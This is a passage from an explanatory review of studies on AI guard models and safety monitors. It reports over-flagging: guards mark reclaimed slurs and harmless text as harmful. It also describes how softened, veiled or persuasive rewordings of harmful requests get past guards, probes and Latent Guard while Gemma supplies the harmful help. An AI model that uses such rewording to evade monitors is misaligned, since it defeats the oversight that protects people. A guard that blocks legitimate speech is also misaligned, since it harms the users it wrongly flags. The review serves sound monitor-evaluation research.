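The Hindi results also show why a false positive rate is misleading by itself. The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries were in a different script. It matched nothing, so it missed all the hateful sentences too. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, its highest rate in any language, and also missed 16% of the hateful ones, its highest rate apart from Hindi.

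Small samples can create gaps between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and the worst. The differences between languages in how much hate the guard models missed were larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the differences in the two larger models' false alarms.

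Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide largely on form, but the results don't quite establish that. The keyword list did no better than guessing, so PolyGuard's 0.87 in English must come from something the list lacks. A system that uses meaning can also fall short of a native speaker if it interprets that meaning badly. The guard models were also working outside their intended task, because their developers built them to check conversations with chatbots.

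The title's other claim, that judging by behaviour would work better, remains untested. Sabadin and colleagues predict that such a system would separate harmful messages from harmless look-alikes in every language, with smaller differences between languages. Testing this would require matched pairs like the secrecy messages, and they found no public dataset of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. They acknowledge that the approach would expose more private conversation to analysis, because the system would need to know who is talking to whom. They also disclose that all three have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems, though they tested none of its products.

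### Harm that no single part contains

A video can be harmful even when its individual scenes, or its picture and sound, are harmless on their own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such videos in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. Viewers understand them by combining the parts, as they would with a silent video of three shots: a cake on a low table, an empty room, and a dog licking its nose beside a bare plate. No shot shows the dog eating the cake, but every viewer knows that it did.

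The first step was to check that people see the harm. One group watched whole videos, and another saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order. Of the harmful videos from real social media, the first group judged about 94% to be harmful and the second group about 6%.

AI models did much worse. Wang and colleagues collected 178 harmful videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and 122 harmless ones on related topics. In 128 of the harmful videos the harm was spread across scenes, and in the other 50 it came from combining picture and sound. The table shows the percentage of harmful videos each model detected, first with a general moderation prompt and then with a written safety policy.

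| Model | Type of video | General prompt | With a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Across scenes | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Across scenes | 17.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Across scenes | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Picture and sound | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture and sound | 18.0 | 36.0 |

No model detected more than 40% of the harmful videos, while each judged at least 95% of the harmless ones correctly. A model that flagged a harmful video for the wrong reason got no credit, although a working monitor would still have stopped the video. The real detection rates may therefore be somewhat higher. Newer versions of some of these models have since come out.

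The policy helped less here than in the earlier test with pictures and questions, possibly because it defined all the unsafe categories and so didn't indicate which kind of harm to look for.

Limited visual input did not explain the models' failures. In a separate test on artificial videos, increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and sharper pictures didn't help beyond a moderate resolution. Instructions to identify the parts and then consider how they relate helped somewhat, but training helped much more. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on artificial videos with written explanations of the harm, detection rose by more than 60 points for the strongest models. It also rose sharply on the real videos, without more false alarms.

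### Reclaimed slurs

The opposite error is to flag a friendly post because it contains alarming words. People targeted by a slur sometimes reclaim it, using it among themselves to express pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

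A system that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. The systems' agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

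The definitions helped some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved the most, but mainly because its scores fell for all posts, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It raised fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss real abuse.

Part of the disagreement comes from the test's design. The annotators were supposed to imagine that the writer belonged to the community, but the basic prompt for the models didn't mention this. Many of these posts, like the message about keeping chats secret, can't be judged without knowing who wrote them. The guard models' labels also had to be converted, because flagging a post as "unsafe" isn't quite the same as judging a slur to be derogatory.

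False alarms are not limited to slurs. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two students reviewed 500 sentences from the web and would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so this figure overstates the rate for ordinary text.

### From posts to AI answers

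A platform can check the sender's account and earlier posts and compare how thousands of people use the same word. Zhu and colleagues' method depends on that comparison. A chatbot's monitor usually lacks this evidence. It may have only one conversation, and nobody else may ever use "the dentist appointment" to mean a surprise party.

However, a chatbot often has to understand a code before it can give useful help. If someone asks how to make a brick and nothing suggests cake, the model will describe clay and kilns. To get a cake recipe, the user has to explain the code or give enough clues, and a monitor that reads the whole conversation will have the same clues. It might still overlook them, as the models in the Pokémon test often did. The user also doesn't have to give any clues when the model can do the job without knowing the secret, as with the reminder about the party.

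Who is speaking matters less for much of what a chatbot writes. Advice to put water on burning oil is dangerous whether it comes from a person or a machine. Facts about the reader, such as a nut allergy, can still matter, and so can the purpose of a message the user plans to send to someone else. If a user asks a chatbot to draft the message about keeping chats secret, an output classifier has the same problem as a platform, but with less information about the people involved. Reclaimed slurs are similarly difficult when a user wants help translating or editing a post.

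The video results apply more directly, because a long answer can also contain steps that are harmless separately and dangerous together. A classifier that judges each passage alone can't detect that danger. Reading the answer from the beginning gives a classifier the earlier steps, but that may not be enough, since the models Wang and colleagues tested had the whole video and still missed most of the harm.

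## The same request worded three ways: a controlled test of monitors

To test whether wording affects a monitor, Karne changed only the wording of requests to a chatbot. Other studies had already shown that rewording can get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but Karne also measured how the same rewording affects the monitors in front of the model.

### How the test worked

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and gave each one an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the blunt version states it without softening it. In the earlier example of the unwanted dinner, asking what people generally say is indirect, asking for help getting out of the dinner is direct, and asking for a lie that will fool the host would be blunt.

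Each original request was used unchanged as the version for the level it fitted, and the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions. Two language models then rated the explicitness of every version from 1 to 10 and checked whether it still asked for the same thing. Karne accepted a set of three only if the average rating rose by at least two points from each level to the next and both models agreed that the request hadn't changed.

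Two people checked 100 of the sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and rated the indirect version least explicit in 88% and 83%. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Their ratings therefore support the step from indirect to direct better than the step from direct to blunt.

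Karne sent the requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma 4 family goes through the same safety evaluations as Google's Gemini models. Karne sent each version eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Someone who asked only once would get that help less often than these counts suggest.

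Each monitor kept the same threshold, the one that flags 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, for all three levels.

### What Gemma answered and what the guards flagged

Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original requests instead of the softened ones, to test whether Gemma was right to answer the indirect requests because they were milder. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of them (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers said that nearly all of them delivered what was originally requested.

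The guard models became less likely to flag a request as Gemma became more likely to answer it. The last column shows how many of those 344 requests had a version that Gemma answered and the guard missed.

| Guard model | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
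| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict, depended least on wording. It flagged more of the indirect requests than any other monitor, but fewer of the blunt ones. Its figures are also the least exact. So many of its scores are almost exactly 1 that the threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne took a majority vote over three runs, but the number of misses still differs, from 153 in the main results to 162 in a later comparison of thresholds.

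These guards look much better on the same benchmarks in their original wording. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on HarmBench requests of 99.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 98.9 for WildGuard. On Karne's indirect versions of 168 HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 11% and WildGuard about 65%. Karne's thresholds may explain some of the drop but not most of it, because with the same thresholds the two guards flagged 94% and 99% of the blunt requests.

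Length doesn't explain the pattern either. The indirect versions are the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, but every guard flagged more of the blunt versions (32 tokens) than of the shorter direct ones (20 tokens).

### Counting only the requests that the model answers

If the model was going to refuse a request anyway, flagging it doesn't prevent a harmful answer. Karne therefore calculated recall separately for the requests that Gemma refused and those that it answered. These are the figures for the indirect versions:

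| Guard model | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 95 of the 647 indirect requests, but Gemma had already refused 81 of those, so the guard could have stopped a harmful answer in only 14 cases. Its recall on the blunt requests was 94%, but nearly all of those flags were also redundant, because Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged six of those 12.

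A formula from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, makes the point more precise. They treat the model's refusals as a detector in their own right and ask how much more a monitor would catch at the same false positive rate. If the model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and the monitor's recall is $h_{\text{ref}}$ on the refused ones and $h_{\text{ans}}$ on the answered ones, the difference is

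$$\Delta = -r\,(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

The negative term is what an operator would lose by relying on the monitor *instead of* the model's refusals. Normally the model still refuses, so that term drops out and the monitor adds $(1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}}$. For Gemma on the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 adds about 2 percentage points and gpt-oss-safeguard about 29. gpt-oss-safeguard has about four times the overall recall of Llama Guard 3, but it stops about thirteen times as many of the requests that Gemma answers.

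*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed judging the monitors in autonomous systems by how much safety they add, how much hazard remains and how much they reduce the system's availability.

Karne goes a bit too far in writing that a catch adds nothing when the model would have refused. Which catches are redundant depends on the model. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, the model answered 482 of the indirect requests, so at least 142 requests that Gemma refused every time needed a monitor with Qwen. Flags on refused requests can also help an operator notice a user who keeps trying.

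The two groups may also differ in severity, because the answered and refused requests at any one level are different requests. Perhaps Gemma answers the milder ones and the guards flag the more serious ones. To check, Karne split the results into eight categories of harm. Across the four guards together, recall in every category was between 1.1 and 1.9 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, so this doesn't fully rule out that explanation. The first table avoids the problem because it compares each request with itself.

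### Why a high ranking score hides the misses

The last column of the table gives AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. This is the same measure as "separation" in the hate speech test. WildGuard flagged only 54% of the indirect requests, despite a high AUROC of 0.96 on them.

Both numbers can be right because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. If every harmful request scored higher than exactly 95% of the harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.95. But an operator who can accept only 1% false positives has to set the threshold above the scores of 99% of the harmless prompts, and the monitor would then miss every harmful request.

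Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a real case almost this extreme. The monitor was meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in material the agent was reading. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it detected none of 38 unsafe cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns that average measures often hide what happens at very low false positive rates.

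AUROC also pools answered and refused requests, so a monitor can get a good score largely from requests the model would have refused.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39 and Llama Guard 3's from 321 to 272. Recall was still higher on refused requests than on answered ones for every monitor at every threshold Karne tried.

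The results also depend on which harmless traffic is used to set the thresholds. When Karne reset them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations, the same 1% rule produced stricter thresholds. WildGuard then missed 258 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard missed 330.

### Reading activations instead of text

The model may recognize the harm internally even when it answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gave some reason to think so, reporting that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in their activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how harmful it judged the instruction to be.

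The same researchers used this finding to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which checks whether the activations at the end of a request are closer to the average for known harmful prompts or for harmless ones. According to their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy on harmful prompts that used persuasion techniques when reading a Qwen2 model's activations, while Llama Guard 3 reached 17.8%.

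Karne tested a version of Latent Guard and two probes, all of which read Gemma's activations. On the indirect requests, the three monitors flagged between 66% and 71% of the requests Gemma refused, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. Each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, more than any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

Gemma's activations along the harmfulness direction show why Latent Guard failed. Karne measured them in standard deviations of the harmless prompts, which put the 1% threshold at 2.1. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For 284 requests, Gemma refused the direct version and answered the indirect one. Softening the wording of these requests lowered the reading by 2.4 on average, even though their substance hadn't changed.

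This could mean that the monitor is detecting Gemma's decision to answer, or that Gemma and the monitor are both responding to the wording. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing 15 models on requests that one model refused and another answered. If a reading reflects a model's own decision, it should be higher in the model that refused. Readings at the end of the request, where Latent Guard takes them, mostly didn't follow this pattern. Wording is therefore the better explanation for Latent Guard's failures, although a reading can be independent of refusal and still be poor at detecting harm. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked reworded requests by harm more accurately than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models.

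A reading taken later, just before the model starts its reply, did better. It caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate. But it closely tracked each model's decision about whether to refuse, and some of the improvement came from refusals the researchers had missed because they searched only for standard phrases.

Probes can also learn to detect phrasing instead of harmful content. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data. They then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the innocent prompts from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between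 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase malicious requests in those datasets. Dependence on phrasing can cause both false alarms like these and misses like those of Karne's monitors.

### Why a second monitor helped so little

Combining monitors could help if they missed different requests. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor in the pair did. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. However, the pair's false positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116.

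With the combined false positive rate held to 1%, the best pair of monitors missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

I think the main reason for this is that two monitors sharing a 1% allowance of false alarms each need a stricter threshold, which used up nearly all the benefit of the second monitor. Karne instead attributes it to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. But Karne also calculated how many requests each pair would miss if the two monitors' failures were unrelated, and the best pair would still miss 149, compared with 153 for one monitor.

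### Pushing a guard towards bluntness

So far, this evidence shows that flags and wording go together. Karne also intervened inside Qwen3Guard to see whether bluntness itself changes the verdict.

The method is called steering. Karne ran the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests through Qwen3Guard and calculated the average difference between their activations. This gives a direction $e$ and an average distance $s$. Karne then took indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, and changed the activations $h$ at eight of the guard's layers while it read them:

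$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, e$$

The text stayed the same. At $\alpha = 1$, the push is as large as the average shift from an indirect request to its blunt version. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged under this push and under three alternatives of the same size.

| Size of push ($\alpha$) | Towards bluntness | Bluntness, harm direction removed | Bluntness learned from harmless text | Random direction |
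|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction is a control, because steering in any direction might disrupt the guard and make it flag everything. Steering in the random direction had almost no effect, so the size of the steering change can't explain the result.

A more serious worry is that the bluntness direction is partly a harm direction. Blunt versions of harmful requests tend to contain more alarming words and state bad intent more plainly, so the average difference could reflect harmfulness as well as bluntness. Karne therefore calculated a new direction from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, also rewritten at three levels. Pushing along this direction still raised the flag rate to 96%, so the effect doesn't require a direction learned from harmful content.

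Karne also removed the part of the original push that lay along the guard's own harm direction, which was calculated much like Gemma's. The flag rate still reached 85%, while the guard's harm reading barely moved. The guard may represent harm in ways this direction doesn't capture, so the remaining effect could still be related to harm.

Karne reports no test in which *harmless* requests were pushed towards bluntness. If Qwen3Guard flagged those too, bluntness alone would be enough for a flag. If it didn't, the guard must be combining bluntness with some sign of harm that it had already detected in the indirect request. The second possibility seems more likely to me, because the guard flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, although they are plainly worded. In that case, the guard has some of the information it needs but gives too much weight to the request's wording. This would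 also fit Karne's finding that retraining the guard on differently worded requests greatly reduced its misses.

### How far the result reaches

The people who checked Karne's rewordings saw all three versions side by side, so we can't tell from their judgments whether someone who saw only the indirect version would recognize the harm. If a person wouldn't recognize it, it would be unfair to count a guard's miss as a failure.

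In a follow-up on robots, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) took five ordinary kitchen tasks for a simulated robot and attached a harmful reason to each, again at three levels of explicitness. They also attached harmless reasons of similar length for comparison. People labelled 82% of the indirect instructions as harmful, but Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6% of them, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged none.

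That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse the guards did, because the people also labelled 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful, while the guards flagged none. Karne and Balaji also reset the thresholds using harmless robot instructions. With most guards, the robot still completed the task unflagged in at least half of its runs on indirect instructions until the guard was flagging about 10% of the harmless ones. So at a similar rate of false alarms, the guards still did worse than people, but the gap was much smaller than 82% against 6%. The study is also small, with 51 reasons in one simulated kitchen.

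The main result also held for Qwen3-32B, which answered 470 requests in softer wording that it had refused in harsher wording. The four guards missed between 195 and 422 of them. The evidence from activations covers fewer models, since all three activation monitors used Gemma's activations and Karne steered only Qwen3Guard. Gemma also ran with its thinking mode off and without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator normally supplies), so a deployed version might refuse more.

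Every request was a single message in English. Real users may not phrase things the way Claude does, and someone who gets a refusal can rephrase and try again. The set also leaves out some of the most dangerous subjects. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rewrite, most of them about biology. The results are therefore little evidence of how monitors handle indirect requests on biological weapons, where a miss could matter most.

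These monitors classified requests, so applying the results to answers is an inference. A guard that treats bluntness as a sign of harm in a request may well do the same in an answer. The answer to a softly worded question could be softly worded too, though it could also be more concrete than the question. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can all classify answers as well as requests, and Karne had collected thousands of Gemma's answers, but the study doesn't report any guard results for them.

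## Other rewording experiments and why their results differ

Several other groups have reworded texts and checked whether a verdict changed, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, most guard models missed at least a third of harmful requests after rewording, while in another, rewording made almost no difference. Differences in what each group reworded and how explain much of the conflict.

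### Harmful requests in veiled language

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 very unsafe requests from the public test set SimpleSafetyTests. Thirteen were guard models, and the other two were the chat model Mistral 7B with two different prompts. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote every request as a veiled expression, which implies its aim through euphemism, metaphor or ambiguous language. They did this by hand because automatic methods had often changed the meaning.

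| Model | Plain requests missed | Veiled requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (four versions) | 0–1% | 3–9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's prompt | 2% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 38% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 39% |
| Original Llama Guard | 14% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 51% |

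Two Nvidia versions of Llama Guard, not shown in the table, missed 21% and 34% of the veiled requests. Only IBM's Granite Guardian models missed fewer than 10%. Llama Guard 3 8B did much worse than the Granite Guardian models, although it accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025.

With 100 requests, a miss rate of about 35% could be off by nine points either way, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is unreliable. In the two Mistral rows, the prompt written for MD-Judge, another guard model, cut misses on plain requests from 13 to 2, but only from 38 to 36 on veiled ones.

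Llama Guard 3 8B still flagged 68% of the veiled requests, compared with 15% of the indirect ones in Karne's test. The studies used different requests and thresholds, and Bassani and Sanchez give no rating of how indirect their versions were, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Granite Guardian's low miss rates may also come with false alarms that this test couldn't detect. No model flagged more than three of the study's 100 harmless prompts, but the study didn't include veiled versions of those prompts. A guard that flagged everything phrased in a roundabout way would do very well on the veiled hazardous requests, but it would also flag harmless requests phrased that way.

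### Slang, persuasion and the model's own refusals

Mishra and colleagues did include reworded harmless requests, testing 536 of them alongside 1,712 reworded harmful ones. They also compared monitors with the refusals of 15 models at the same false positive rate (median 4.5%), and the table gives fuller results from that comparison.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the request | 23% |
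| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe, reading the end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |
| Jev | 67% |

Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. It caught 52% of the harmful requests that the models answered, compared with 19% for Llama Guard 3. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size or training data, so it's hard to know why it did so well.

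The totals combine very different kinds of rewording. The models refused 65% of the harmful requests after surface changes such as slang, misspellings and technical terms, 24% of those in jailbreak-style wrappers (framings meant to get around a model's safety training), and 5% of those presented with a persuasive argument. The overall figure depends heavily on this mix, since 750 of the 1,712 harmful requests used persuasion. Without those 750, the models would have refused roughly half of the rest.

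Persuasion affected the separate classifiers too. At its usual threshold, Llama Guard 3 missed 89% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form. Jev, also at its usual threshold, changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form. Llama Guard 3 still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, with AUROC falling by at most 0.03 for any kind of rewording. The scores of the harmful requests it missed had dropped below the threshold but were still higher than those of most harmless requests.

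Lowering the threshold can catch more harmful requests, but it can also flag harmless ones that sound strange. Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the models refused about 1%. A linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded harmless requests.

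Even this test lacks a useful control, which is harmless requests accompanied by a persuasive argument. Its harmless requests had either jailbreak-style wrappers or alarming words, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would flag someone who gives an honest reason for an innocent request.

### Ordinary paraphrases of answers

A guard model's verdict can also change when the rewording isn't meant to soften the answer. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models. They had a language model paraphrase each answer, keeping its meaning and tone, and checked whether any paraphrase changed the verdict between safe and unsafe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, low enough to be classified as unsafe.

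How often verdicts flipped depended on the score of the original answer. When a guard classified an answer as safe with high confidence (a score of at least 0.75), fewer than 1% of verdicts flipped. For scores between 0.25 and 0.75, between 24% and 83% flipped, depending on the guard. Some of these flips are unavoidable because the scores start near the threshold between safe and unsafe. But even when a guard classified an answer as unsafe with high confidence (a score of 0.25 or lower), between 36% and 75% of verdicts flipped. Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on half of these answers and its 1B version on three quarters.

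If those answers really were harmful, an ordinary paraphrase could get many of them past the guard. But the flip rate compares a guard's verdicts with each other, not with a human judgment, so some flips may have corrected false alarms. The rates may also be high because unsafe scores were rare. If a guard gives nearly every answer a high safety score, an answer with a low score is unusual, and its paraphrases will tend to score closer to normal.

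The groups may also have been very small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but percentages such as 83.33 and 35.71 match 5 answers out of 6 and 5 out of 14.

Pinneri and Louizos also tried paraphrases in odd styles, including legalese and pirate talk. These flipped the verdict on 6% to 13% of the confidently safe answers for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, and on 19% and 49% for the two Granite Guardian models. Bassani and Sanchez had tested the same two Granite Guardian models, so the models' low miss rates on veiled requests may come partly from a tendency to flag unusual English. This is only indirect evidence, because pirate talk is not a euphemism and the guards judged answers instead of requests.

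### Guards that judge an agent's actions

Rewording hardly mattered in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email or making a payment. Each guard reads the user's instruction, what the agent has done so far and the proposed action, then decides whether to block that action. The test included 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe, based on 58 user instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the instructions.

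Each instruction had six English rewordings: one with typos, four in styles such as terse or very polite, and one written by a person. It also had translations into up to five languages and a placebo that changed only the spacing. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% under the real rewordings, so without the placebo it would have appeared very sensitive to wording.

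The table gives results for eight of the guards. The last two columns show how much more often verdicts changed than under the placebo, in percentage points.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by placebo | Extra changes, English rewording | Extra changes, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
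| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.5% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

English rewording added at most 1.4 points for any general-purpose guard. The largest effects were on AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two guards built specifically to judge agents. Translation had a larger effect than English rewording on every guard whose results changed at all, possibly because the agent's notes often restated the request in English, so the guard's input contained two versions that didn't seem to match.

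The average effect of rewording can be small even when some individual effects are large. When one request for hotel recommendations was in Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the related steps to blocking 92%. Very polite English lowered the false positive rate of one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, by 4.8 points and raised that of another, Qwen 3.5 9B, by 3.0.

### Why softening matters more than paraphrasing

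The four studies changed different things:

| Study | Text that changed | Type of change | What the guard judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassani and Sanchez | Harmful requests | Deliberate veiling | The request |
| Mishra and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Surface changes, persuasion, jailbreak-style wrappers, alarming words | The request |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Answers | Neutral paraphrase, odd styles | The answer |
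| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | Users' instructions to agents | Neutral rewording, translation | The agent's next action |

In the agent study, the researchers reworded only the user's instructions, which were ordinary tasks such as finding a hotel or showing unread emails. The attacks that such guards are meant to stop usually hide in web pages, files and other material that the agent reads. Making the user's request more polite doesn't change an attack in a web page, so even a guard that looked only for alarming words in that page would give the same verdict. The study shows that most guards tolerate changes to the wording of a harmless instruction, but it doesn't test whether they can recognize a hazard that is worded harmlessly.

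Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict with and without the instruction in all 3,660 comparisons. The agent's history and proposed action were evidently enough to decide. The model was therefore immune to rewording in this test, but that is no evidence that it would catch a mildly worded harmful request when the request may be the only thing to judge.

The type of rewording also matters when the guard has to judge the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rejected any rewording that added urgency, permission or a wider scope, whereas persuasive framing adds an argument that the request is legitimate. Mishra and colleagues provide the best comparison because they tested the same models on both surface changes and persuasion. The models refused far fewer harmful requests after persuasion.

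Pinneri and Louizos are harder to fit into this explanation, since they also asked for neutral paraphrases but found high flip rates. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. An answer counted as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changed the verdict. If each paraphrase has a chance $q$ of doing so, and the chances are independent, then with $n$ paraphrases

$$\text{share of answers that flip} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

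If each of ten paraphrases had a 7% chance of flipping the verdict on an answer, about half the answers would flip at least once. Individual English rewordings changed ShieldAgent's verdicts 2.4% to 7.1% of the time, before subtracting the placebo. A flip rate of 50% in one study and a few per cent in the other could therefore reflect similar sensitivity to a single paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos also had no placebo, and they reported unsafe answers separately, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger averaged over all steps.

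### How much model size explains

The frontier models in the agent study barely changed their verdicts, while the guards that missed veiled requests were mostly small, with up to about 10 billion parameters. This doesn't show that large models have solved the problem, because many small models in the agent study were also steady under English rewording. Qwen 3.5 4B changed by 0.6 points beyond the placebo, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.

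Model size seemed to matter more for translation. Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead.

None of these studies used a frontier model as a monitor for deliberately softened harmful requests, so it's unclear how much extra capability would help. It might help a lot with requests whose aim is clear from context. But a frontier model might still need instructions to look for an implied aim, since in the earlier test with pictures and questions, models often overlooked hazards that they could recognize once given a safety policy.

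### Did the rewording keep the meaning?

If rewording makes a request less harmful, a guard may be right to change its verdict. The studies differ a lot in how carefully they ruled this out.

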